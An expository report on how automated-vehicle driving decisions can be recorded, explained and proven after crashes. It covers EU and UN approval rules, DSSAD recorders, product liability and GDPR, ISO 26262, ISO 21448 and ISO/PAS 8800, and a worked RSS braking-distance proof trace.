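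The manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. To do this, it needs an audited safety management system and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on these and on monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks. This gives written argument more weight, because an authority with no fixed pass mark has to decide whether the manufacturer's reasons are good. However, those reasons concern the system in general and would not explain why a particular car drove into a closed lane.

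The manufacturer must keep reporting once its vehicles are on the road. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes duties to report critical and significant occurrences. Regulation 2022/1426 already imposes similar duties in the EU. The manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay of a critical occurrence, such as a collision in which somebody needs medical help. It has a month to report certain other problems that it needs to remedy, and it must report on safety performance every year. These duties cover occurrences and performance, but the reports give the authority a reason to demand a fuller account.

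The UN rules appear to contain no requirement to explain an individual driving decision. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists no such duty in its summary of the GTR, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) does not include it among the topics for the guidance on both sets of rules. WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The guidance could influence how much detail authorities expect in a safety case, but a new duty would be out of place in it because its purpose is to help people apply the rules.

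### What the on-board recorder stores

The two sets of rules require different recorders. Regulation 2022/1426 lists 17 occurrences that a driverless vehicle must log while its automated driving system is active. They include activation and deactivation, requests to a remote operator, the start and end of emergency operation, collisions, system failures, and manoeuvres that bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Each entry must contain the date, time, GPS position, software version and "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate".

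This is the closest the Regulation comes to requiring an explanation of a decision, but the requirement is weak. The Regulation does not define "reason" or specify when one is appropriate. For the car that brakes at a pedestrian crossing, "risk of collision" would probably be enough. An investigator would learn more from an entry showing that the planner had responded to a pedestrian and not to the brake lights of the van in front, but the manufacturer does not have to record that. The recording rules also do not require a check that the stored reason is true. If the software logged "pedestrian" whenever it detected one nearby, the entry for this stop could be false in the same way as the message on the passenger's screen.

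The timestamps are also fairly coarse, with a resolution of one second, and may be off by one second. A car at 40 km/h travels about 11 metres in that time. The record must preserve the order of entries that share a timestamp, but it has no entry for when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The Regulation recommends space for 2,500 timestamps, roughly six months of use. Once the space is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

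A car can also make a serious mistake without this recorder logging it. Suppose a car under EU rules did what seven Waymo cars did on 18 May 2026 and drove smoothly between cones into a closed lane without hitting anything. Entering a closed lane is not on the list of events the recorder must log. Lane changes are, but the recorder has to keep them only if an emergency manoeuvre, a collision, an aborted lane change or a trigger of the ordinary crash recorder follows within 30 seconds. If none did, and the car did not request remote help, the recorder might have nothing to log. Anyone who relied on it alone could then miss the event, although the manufacturer's other mandatory processes for collecting data on safety-relevant incidents may capture it.

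The UN rules require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which stores much more than an ordinary crash recorder. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, compare it to an aircraft's black box. Their employer, the British research company TRL, advised the UK government on what the device should record. An ordinary crash recorder typically starts only when a collision is severe enough to fire the airbags, so it may record nothing when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. A DSSAD is meant to cover those collisions, near misses and emergency manoeuvres.

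It stores two kinds of data. The first is a log of time-stamped events. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists several, including when the system is switched on or off, when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and how it responds to failures. The second is a continuous series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision, covering the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors. In spring 2026 the experts drafting the recorder rules agreed to require visual images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records this change for UN Regulation No. 185, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records the same interval for the GTR.

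If the car at the crossing had braked too late and hit the woman, the two recorders could answer these questions:

| Question | Recorder under Regulation 2022/1426 | DSSAD under the UN rules |
|---|---|---|
| Was the system driving? | Yes, from the activation log | Yes, from the activation log |
| When did emergency braking begin? | Yes, to within about a second | Yes, with measurements of the car's motion |
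| Where was the woman? | No | Yes, if she was in view of the recorded images |
| Did the software detect her? | Only if the "reason" entry refers to her | Perhaps, depending on which sensor information it stores |
| Why did the planner not brake sooner? | No | No |

The first row matters most for deciding who is responsible. Chen and Hynd note that in Great Britain, a record showing that the system was in control would make the company behind it legally liable, rather than the person in the driver's seat. Under the draft provisions in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle's display must also show when someone activated or deactivated the system, though data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. A driver wrongly accused of causing a crash could therefore check the display first.

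Images are a large improvement, but they only show what was in front of the camera, and the software may have misinterpreted it. A clear picture of cones across lane 3 would not show whether the car had recognised them.

Chen and Hynd propose comparing what the system planned to do, what it did and what the manufacturer claimed in its safety case. This would narrow the search for the fault. If the system planned to stop before the crossing and the car slid past it, the investigator should look at the brakes, the control software and the road surface. If it planned to keep going, the fault lies in planning, prediction or perception. To locate it, the investigator would need to know what objects the software had detected and what the planner had evaluated, and a list of events and speeds doesn't contain that.

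Keeping the list short limits the recording burden on manufacturers, which TRL tried to do when it separated essential items from merely useful ones. Still, the reason for a manoeuvre need not take up much space if the software has one in readable form. A planner that uses explicit rules could store the number of the rule that determined the manoeuvre, and the EU's "reason" field already has room for it.

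### What international bodies have asked for

A separate WP.29 group is working on AI, and its draft comes closer to addressing this problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists seven risks that affect an AI system throughout its life, including insufficient documentation and traceability. It also lists risks in the model's design, training, data and testing, and gives examples of how to manage them. It takes these partly from ISO 26262 and other standards.

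Naming poor traceability as a safety risk is sensible, because without good traceability, engineers who find a fault in a neural network may be unable to tell which other behaviour a repair will affect. But the document is an unfinished reference with illustrative practices, not an approval requirement. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) says the group has asked for an extension until June 2027.

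The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body for transport policy, went further in its 2025 report on AI in automated vehicles and called for driving AI to be explainable. It has no power to require this, and regulators would still have to decide how detailed an explanation must be and how to check it. If they adopted the ISO/IEC definition, a manufacturer would need evidence that the pedestrian had influenced the braking.

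### Getting evidence after a crash

Under approval law, information goes mostly to authorities. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, gives people injured by a car a way to obtain it. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Earlier cars stay under the 1985 directive even if they crash later, and that directive requires the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A major software update may bring an older car under the new directive, because a recital treats a substantially modified product as new from the time of the modification.

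The directive counts software as a product. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, with some exceptions, and only individuals can claim. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in its construction-zone incidents, so the directive would not help anyone find out about them.

Under Article 9, an injured person who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The manufacturer must then hand over the relevant evidence it has. In the case of the woman at the crossing, this could include the recorder's data, the manufacturer's fuller logs and the parts of the hazard analysis that the approval authority could read only on the manufacturer's premises. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a document.

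Most claimants could not understand raw logs from an automated car. Article 9(6) lets a court require evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable" form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. Under one recital, this can include new documents that the manufacturer creates by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A court could therefore order a readable timeline of what each stage of the software produced in the ten seconds before the crash.

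It is less clear whether a court could order the engineer's replay experiment described earlier, because that would produce new evidence. A court-appointed expert with access to the software might be able to run the experiment under national rules. The directive gives the claimant a right to evidence, but the claimant may still have to pay someone to turn that evidence into an explanation.

### When a court can presume a defect

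The claimant still has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Article 10 makes this easier through several presumptions. A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these cases:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred.
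- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

Approval rules matter in the second case. Regulation 2022/1426 requires a driverless vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h. Suppose the woman was crossing at 5 km/h in plain view when the car hit her at 40 km/h. She could argue that the car had failed to meet this requirement. If the court agreed, it would presume the car was defective, even if no one had established whether perception or planning had failed.

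She would need evidence of speeds and positions, which not every recorder would provide. The EU list of occurrences does not include the car's speed, and an ordinary crash recorder might not have started. A DSSAD with images and data on the car's motion would make her case much easier to prove. A missing recorder could also help her because, according to one of the directive's recitals, the presumption that applies when a product breaks safety requirements also covers products that lack a logging function required by law.

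Article 10(4) applies when a claimant, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant shows that either is likely, the court must presume it. A recital gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that a claimant need not explain the AI system's particular characteristics to show that the difficulty exists.

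A person injured by an opaque neural network thus gets help with the burden of proof instead of an explanation. That may well be more useful to someone who needs money for medical treatment. It is less useful to an engineer or regulator who wants to prevent the next crash, because a court can award compensation without establishing the cause.

These presumptions give manufacturers some reason to build systems whose decisions can be explained. A manufacturer can rebut any of them, and a reliable record showing that the car detected the woman at once and braked as hard as physically possible would be a strong defence. A manufacturer that could not reconstruct the decision would have a much weaker one. But a detailed record can also prove the claimant's case, so a company that expected its records to be embarrassing might prefer to store only what the law requires and accept the risk that claimants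 could still show that a defect was likely.

Claimants do not have to work out which company's component failed before suing. If a supplier's perception software made the car defective, the manufacturer can be liable for the whole car, and the supplier can also be liable. The two companies may then need a precise causal explanation to settle between themselves who pays.

### Why data protection law seldom helps

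The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) appears to offer a more direct route. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person subject to such a decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase generously in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. Telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If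 Dun & Bradstreet believed that the information contained trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or the court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

The word "actually" makes this close to a requirement for faithfulness. Like the engineer's replay, the suggested method tests whether changing one factor changes the outcome. It would be an excellent standard for explaining driving decisions if the GDPR applied to them.

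Article 22 of the GDPR usually doesn't apply to a vehicle's driving decisions. A collision can affect a person significantly, so a pedestrian at a crossing could argue that it does apply. But the planner decides where the car should go and treats her as a moving object to avoid. It does not use information about her to reach a conclusion about her, as a credit assessment does about a customer. If a court extended Article 22 to cover this, every adjustment of speed near a pedestrian could count as a decision about that person, and a car can make several of these per second. Lawmakers probably didn't intend that.

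Identification is another obstacle. Camera images of a pedestrian can be personal data if someone can identify her. But Article 11 of the GDPR does not require a company to identify strangers in its recordings merely to answer their requests. If the company can show that it cannot identify them, the right of access does not apply unless they supply information that makes identification possible, such as the time and place of the crash.

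Passengers and injured pedestrians can still use the ordinary right of access, which does not depend on Article 22, to get a copy of their personal data. The copy might include a trip record or images in which they appear, though the company may have to obscure other people in the images. This data could be valuable evidence before a lawsuit begins, but the company would not have to explain why the planner acted as it did.

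The stronger right applies more naturally to decisions made around the journey. For example, a robotaxi company might automatically close a passenger's account because cabin-camera software reported misuse, or an insurer might automatically refuse cover because of a driving score. If the effect on the person was serious enough, they could demand the kind of explanation the Court described, including what would have had to be different for the company or insurer to decide otherwise.

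## What evidence do ISO 26262 and related standards ask for?

Approval law requires a manufacturer to argue that its automated driving system is safe, but leaves most of the method to the engineers. They largely follow ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. The standard requires a hazard analysis, requirements traceable through design, code and tests, and a safety case. It does not require an explanation of why a car made a particular decision. A newer document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, comes closer to requiring one, because engineers who follow it must work out how an error in an AI component could arise and lead to harm.

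### From a hazard to an ASIL

The work starts with the concept phase, the subject of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). Engineers define the system, list the hazards that its malfunctions could cause, and assign each one an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that sets how rigorous the later work must be.

Take the car and the woman at the crossing again, but suppose that the car has no driver and that a software fault stops the system from braking. Engineers rate this event on three scales:

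- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). A car at 40 km/h can kill a pedestrian, so this is S3.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4. It measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the software fails. A city car meets people at crossings on almost every trip, so this is E4.
- Controllability runs from C0 (easy to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible). Nobody is at the wheel, and engineers can't count on the woman to jump clear, so this is C3.

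The table in *How to Stay Out of the News with ISO26262 Compliant Verification* gives ASIL D for this combination. When all three ratings are 1 or above, their sum determines the result. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM, which means that ordinary quality management is enough.

If the same function only backed up an attentive driver, and at least 90% of drivers would avoid the collision, controllability would fall to C2 and the grade to ASIL C. Removing the driver therefore tends to raise the function's grade, because nobody can correct its mistakes.

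Braking hard for no reason is a separate hazard, since the van behind may run into the car. Engineers might choose S2, E4 and C2, which gives ASIL B. Another team could defend different ratings, particularly if it disagreed about whether the van driver would react in time. An auditor therefore needs to see the reasoning behind each rating as well as the result.

### From a safety goal to code and tests

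Each hazard with an ASIL needs a safety goal. As *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains, the goal takes on the hazard's ASIL and passes it to every requirement that engineers derive from the goal. For the crossing, with invented figures, the chain might look like this:

1. Safety goal, ASIL D: the car brakes in time for a pedestrian on a crossing.
2. System requirement: braking begins within 0.3 seconds of a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing.
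3. Software requirement for the planner: when the list of detected objects includes a pedestrian on the crossing, request braking within 0.05 seconds.
4. Design and code: a named function compares the pedestrian's distance with the car's stopping distance.
5. Tests: engineers feed the function pedestrians at various distances and check its output and timing.

The links between these levels must work in both directions. An auditor can follow them from a safety goal to find requirements that nobody has tested. LDRA's *ISO 26262, functional safety, and ASILs*, a guide from a company that sells software-testing tools, adds that the links reveal superfluous code. Someone has to justify any function that does not trace back to a requirement.

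Part 8 of the standard sets conditions that each requirement must meet. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, which matches one of the chip company's software processes to the standard clause by clause, covers these conditions, which include being unambiguous, comprehensible, feasible and verifiable. "Comprehensible" is the closest Part 8 comes to explainability, but it applies to the wording of a requirement, not to the car's behaviour. An auditor can learn from the safety documents that the planner should brake for pedestrians and how the engineers checked that it does, but not whether, on a particular occasion, it braked for a pedestrian or for the brake lights of the van in front.

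If a log showed which function had requested the braking, an investigator could still follow the traceability links from that function back to the requirement and the safety goal. But engineers create these links before the car goes on sale, so the log has to come from another source.

### Independent confirmation and the safety case

After developers check their own work, ISO 26262 calls for independent reviews of the main documents, an audit of the process and an assessment of whether the system achieves functional safety. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the developing department in management, resources and the authority to release the product. The assessor can still work for the same company, so the assessment doesn't replace the approval authority's own examination.

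The standard also makes a safety case mandatory, as *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) notes. Engineers usually build one from the top down. They start with a broad claim, divide it into smaller ones, and continue until a document or test result can support each of them. The top claim for the crossing might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at crossings on mapped city streets. It could rest on these:

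- Perception reports pedestrians early enough. The evidence is detection rates from recorded and staged crossings, broken down by light, weather and type of pedestrian.
- Whenever perception reports a pedestrian on the crossing, the planner requests braking in time. The evidence is tests, code reviews and perhaps a mathematical proof.
- The brakes respond even if one component fails. The evidence is hardware tests, including some in which engineers deliberately cause a fault.

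The engineers must then argue that these claims are enough to support the top claim, and state their assumptions. They might assume that nobody enters the crossing faster than a certain speed. An auditor can accept every test result and still reject the case because it doesn't cover a child running out from behind a parked van.

A proof needs the same scrutiny. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) points out that researchers had proved complex automotive control systems safe in a given environment without showing how the proofs contribute to a convincing safety argument. At the crossing, someone could correctly prove that the planner always brakes for a reported pedestrian, but the car could still hit the woman if perception never reported her, because the proof covers only the planner.

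### How the standard rates formal methods

Part 6 covers software, and its tables rate methods at each ASIL. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against the method. Companies choose a suitable combination of methods for the ASIL and must be able to justify it.

The tables distinguish between three kinds of notation. Informal notation has no strict rules and includes ordinary sketches. Semi-formal notation has fixed rules for how to write a statement or draw a diagram, but its meaning may be incomplete. Formal notation defines both form and meaning exactly, so a computer can reason about it. Formal verification uses that exactness to prove that a design or program has a certain property. For software units, the smallest separately tested pieces of a program,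 the 2018 edition gives these ratings:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal notation | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Semi-formal notation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal notation | + | + | + | + |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Tests based on requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |

A manufacturer can therefore reach ASIL D without writing any formal logic or proving anything. IEC 61508, the older industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, is more demanding on this point. It highly recommends formal methods at its higher safety levels, according to *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*.

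ISO 26262 also has no recommendations on formal methods for feedback loops, where automated driving would most need a proof. A moving car forms such a loop because each steering command changes what the sensors detect next. According to *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, the standard lists formal methods only for software architecture and software units, and treats the software as something that takes an input and returns an output. It therefore offers little help to someone who wants to prove that a car will never enter a closed lane.

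Still, companies can use proofs to replace some of the other work. NVIDIA's process uses SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language. Programmers attach a contract to each function, stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. A program called GNATprove then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract for every permitted input. NVIDIA's engineers don't have to test the requirements they prove this way or keep separate links from those requirements to tests. This is the company's own reading of the standard, and it covers handwritten code, not trained networks.

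A failed proof can also be useful. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022) describes a tool in which engineers write a safety property as a separate "observer" and connect it to a model of the controller. If the property can fail, the tool produces a sequence of inputs that makes it fail. An engineer can replay the sequence and follow the failure step by step, which makes the sequence a better explanation than most test reports.

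Ordinary testing at ASIL D includes tests similar to the engineer's replay experiment. NVIDIA's process requires modified condition/decision coverage for code that its engineers have not proved. For each condition in a decision, a test must show that this condition can change the outcome by itself. If the code brakes for a pedestrian or for brake lights ahead, the tests would include the pedestrian alone, the brake lights alone, and neither. Unlike the replay, these tests show how the code works in general, and nobody has to repeat them for a particular stop.

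### Why a trained network fits this scheme badly

The scheme relies on people writing down what the software must do and then writing code that does it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) notes that data, rather than instructions, essentially determine the behaviour of a machine-learning component such as a neural network. The paper, written by a working group that included engineers from Renault, Continental and Airbus, names specifiability, explainability and verifiability among the seven main challenges for certifying such systems.

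A requirement such as "Detect pedestrians on the crossing" is clear to a person, but nobody can write an exact definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The definition would have to include a child in a costume and exclude a person on a poster. Engineers collect labelled images instead, so in practice the dataset is a large part of the specification. If the dataset lacks a kind of pedestrian, the requirements have a gap, even if the written requirement is flawless.

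Inspecting the code doesn't help much either. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) says that code inspection and structural coverage need special treatment for neural networks, and concludes that some of the standard's process requirements cannot apply to machine-learning units. A typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single photograph of an empty street could run every line of its code and score 100% on a simple coverage measure without showing whether the network recognises pedestrians.

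Neural networks are also harder to repair than conventional programs, in which an engineer can change the faulty function and repeat the tests linked to it. Retraining a network changes many of its weights at once. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) notes that even adapting a validated network to a new task makes the earlier validation obsolete. Ullrich and colleagues did not expect formal safety proofs for complex AI systems at that stage, and argued for methods that test the assumptions hidden in the data. For example, a car can monitor whether its camera images still resemble those used in training, and respond cautiously if they do not.

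In a car with neural networks, engineers can still apply ISO 26262 in full to the brakes, the computer hardware and any planner written as ordinary code. They can sometimes split a safety requirement between a network and an independent checker. The standard is a poor fit for the claim that perception will report the woman, and ISO has written other documents to deal with that claim.

### Hazards without a fault

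A perception system can fail to recognise a pedestrian in front of a low sun even when the camera works and the software runs as its programmers intended. ISO 26262 does not cover a system's normal performance, so a manufacturer could follow the standard without addressing this problem.

ISO 21448 (2022) fills that gap. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards that result from a system's limits or from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual row of cones, that could turn a limitation into dangerous behaviour. They then improve the system or restrict where it may drive, and test again.

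The standard divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Tests can show that the car now copes with a known hazardous situation. Engineers have to search for unknown ones through simulation, long test drives and reports from cars on the road. Because they can never list them all, they then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

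Waymo's recall report on construction zones listed "failing to recognize the construction zone" as one possible defect. If the software was running as designed, an analysis under ISO 21448 would treat the arrangement of cones and signs as a triggering condition and look for the limitation it exposed. This would be a useful explanation of a type of failure, but an investigator would still have to establish whether that failure occurred on 18 May 2026.

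### AI errors and their causes

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this work to AI components and concentrates on machine learning. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish before it has agreed on a full international standard.

Its most important contribution to explanation is a model of how an AI error causes harm. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, describe this cause-and-effect chain and the clauses that require safety analysis to identify its parts. For the woman at the crossing, the chain might run as follows:

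- Triggering condition: the sun is low behind her.
- Functional insufficiency: the network often misses backlit pedestrians, because the training data contained few of them.
- AI error: the list of detected objects leaves her out.
- Effect on the rest of the system: the planner has no pedestrian to respond to.
- Hazardous behaviour: the car does not brake.

This causal chain is much closer to an explanation of a driving decision than anything in ISO 26262, because it is specific and suggests a repair. But engineers write such chains mainly for errors they foresee. To use this one after a crash, an investigator would need evidence that the sun caused the network to miss the woman, perhaps from replaying the recording with different lighting.

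The required strength of that evidence is open to interpretation. Priyadershi and colleagues, all of whom work at NVIDIA, read the clauses as requiring evidence of what happens when someone changes the suspected cause. They acknowledge that other readings are possible and would favour particular methods less than theirs does. They derive 19 criteria for explanatory evidence from this document and three others.

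ISO/PAS 8800 also treats explainability as a safety-related property of an AI system. Its scope statement says such properties "can be used" to construct a convincing safety claim, which allows manufacturers to use explanations but does not require them to. One manufacturer might use explanations to show that a network recognises pedestrians by their shape and not by the painted stripes beneath them. Another might rely mainly on test results and argue that explanations would add little. However, the cause-and-effect chain requires some account of why the network fails, and the second manufacturer would find that harder to give.

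The document also fills the gap that Regulation 2022/1426 leaves on training data. Its clause on data covers whether datasets are complete and representative, and how the data link to the safety requirements. An auditor who follows it has good grounds to ask how many wheelchair users appear in the training images, and what the engineers did if there were too few.

ISO/TS 5083:2025 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating an automated vehicle as a whole. It applies to vehicles that can drive themselves under set conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. A manufacturer can use it to combine the results from the other standards into one safety argument. This matters because a car with a safe planner and safe brakes is still unsafe if its perception fails. ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification, so it too has a lower status than a full international standard.

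### The state of the third edition

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force. ISO reviewed Part 6 in 2024 and confirmed it without changes. Work on a third edition has progressed since then, and its parts are at different published stages. Part 8 covers supporting processes such as managing safety requirements. According to ISO, a 12-week vote on its draft began on 14 October 2026, so the vote should end in early January 2027. ISO's *WD 26262-7.2* showed Part 7 as a working draft in June 2026.

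UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024) predicted that the new edition would be published in 2027 and named AI among the subjects it needed to cover. A revised Part 6 could list software methods that better suit trained networks. The change would take time to reach vehicles, because the draft of Part 8 exempts systems already in production or under development when the new edition appears.

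ISO also plans to replace ISO/PAS 8800 with a series of full standards. In March 2026, it registered a proposal for a part on general requirements, with more detailed parts for particular AI methods to follow. Manufacturers developing a car today have to work with the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800.

### Using the same evidence for the AI Act

A manufacturer that has done all this work already holds much of what Articles 9 and 11 to 15 of the AI Act would require if the Commission carried them into vehicle law. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk Systems*, match the Act's requirements to checks and tests, using general standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk. They deliberately leave out ISO 26262 because it applies to only one sector. Adding the vehicle standards produces a fairly uneven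 overlap:

| AI Act article | Evidence that could serve both | What would be left to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Hazard analysis (ISO 26262), triggering conditions (ISO 21448), chains of AI errors (ISO/PAS 8800) | Assess risks to fundamental rights |
| 11, technical documentation | Safety case, design documents, links from requirements to tests, data records | Add the remaining items in Annex IV, such as the computing resources used for training |
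| 12, logs | Plans for monitoring the system in operation (ISO/PAS 8800) | Build a log that records events automatically throughout the system's life |
| 13, transparency | Known limits and triggering conditions, test results | Write clear instructions for users and help them interpret the output |
| 14, human oversight | Controllability ratings (ISO 26262), analysis of misuse (ISO 21448) | Show that people can notice problems, understand them and intervene |
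| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test results under all three vehicle standards; security work under ISO/SAE 21434 | State the accuracy figures in the instructions |

The standards overlap well with Articles 9, 11 and 15 of the AI Act because those articles cover work that engineers already do to develop a safe system. The overlap is weaker for Articles 12 to 14, which concern what a system records and what people can understand once it is in use, and even an excellent safety case can contain nothing useful to a fleet operator.

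Buscemi and colleagues try out their scheme on a real project with a Swedish car manufacturer. The system detects cyberattacks on the internal network that carries messages between a car's electronic components. A machine-learning model separates normal traffic from suspicious traffic. The engineers use SHAP, a post-hoc method that ranks inputs by their contribution to an output, and the system also applies explicit logic rules. Its records include the detections, the rules that fired and any human overrides.

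A log entry that records which rule flagged a message helps to satisfy the logging requirement in Article 12, gives engineers something to interpret under Article 13, and supports the oversight that Article 14 requires. Engineers can correct wrong labels during development, and a person checks uncertain detections. If the model fails or its confidence drops, the plan is to fall back on simpler rules or human supervision.

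The case gives less evidence that the explanations are true. One check in the scheme is that the system uses a recognised technique to provide explanations people can understand, and another is that heat maps highlight relevant parts of the input. A clear but faulty explanation could pass the first check, and the case study reports no measurements of how faithfully the SHAP rankings or the rules reflect the detector's decisions. Several entries describe what the team should do, such as writing a datasheet for the training data, so the case is partly a plan.

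Attack detection is easier to explain than driving in at least one respect, because an engineer can examine a suspicious message after the alarm, but nobody can review a braking command before the car acts on it. The case also treats the Act's requirements as directly applicable. However, if the detector is a safety component of the car, Article 2(2) excludes those requirements, and the manufacturer would be following the scheme voluntarily.

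### The legal standing of the standards

EU vehicle law doesn't require manufacturers to comply with ISO 26262, but the authority's assessors must know that standard and the predecessor of ISO 21448. This gives the standards considerable influence, because assessors trained in them will probably look for a hazard analysis and traceable requirements. A manufacturer can use another method if it can persuade the authority that the result is just as safe.

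Commercial pressure does more than the law to make companies follow ISO 26262. LDRA states that conformance is not mandatory, but that carmakers usually demand it from their suppliers and a product without it would face a major commercial obstacle. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, calls ISO 26262 "the recognized standard" for functional safety in cars. After a crash, a manufacturer that had ignored the standard would probably have to explain why in court, although following it would not prove that the car was free of defects.

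The standards also give no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Under Article 40, that presumption comes from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU lists in its Official Journal. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for ISO 26262-6:2018 lists no related directives or regulations. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create the presumption either, although that standard is about AI. Buscemi and colleagues expected two future European standards, on risk management and quality management, to provide it. By October 2026, only a quality management standard had appeared.

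Even a harmonised standard would have little direct effect on driving systems, because Article 2(2) of the AI Act excludes them from both the high-risk requirements and Article 40 on harmonised standards. The Commission could change this through vehicle law. If a future version of Regulation 2022/1426 referred to ISO/PAS 8800, authorities could require a cause-and-effect analysis of AI errors and evidence about training data. Manufacturers can currently treat both as optional good practice.

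## How does a logic-based system explain its decision?

A logic-based system explains a decision with a proof trace, which lists in order the facts and rules from which the program derived its conclusion. Unlike the traceability links in ISO 26262, a proof trace concerns a single decision and contains the values the car was using at that moment. An auditor can recheck every step, but needs other evidence to judge whether the sensors were right and whether the rules were good.

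### A braking rule with numbers

Suppose an automated car is following another car on a motorway, and its planner has one rule for this situation: brake if the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The definition of "safe distance" used here comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, published in 2017. RSS assumes a bad case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind speeds up for a moment before it responds, and then brakes less hard. The safe distance is the gap that just prevents a collision:

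> d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / 2b − w² / 2c

Here v is the automated car's speed and w is the speed of the car ahead. The automated car accelerates at a during the response time t and then brakes at b, while the car ahead brakes at c. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Let the automated car travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the car ahead at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The response time is 0.5 s, the acceleration 2 m/s², the automated car's braking 6 m/s² and the other car's braking 8 m/s². The calculation then has three parts:

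- Distance covered before braking starts: 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 15.25 m.
- Distance covered while braking from 31 m/s: 31² / 12 = 80.08 m.
- Distance the car ahead covers while it brakes: 25² / 16 = 39.06 m.

The safe distance is 15.25 + 80.08 − 39.06 = 56.3 m. The automated car needs 95.3 m to stop. If the gap is 50 m, it has only 89.1 m, so it is about 6.3 m short and must brake.

### The trace and two follow-up questions

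A proof trace for this decision could look like this:

1. Fact: the automated car's speed is 30 m/s.
2. Fact: there is a car ahead in the same lane, 50 m away, travelling at 25 m/s.
3. Settings: response time 0.5 s, acceleration 2 m/s², braking 6 and 8 m/s².
4. Rule 1 (the formula): the safe distance is 56.3 m.
5. Rule 2 (a gap smaller than the safe distance is unsafe): the gap is unsafe.
6. Rule 3 (if the gap is unsafe, brake): brake.

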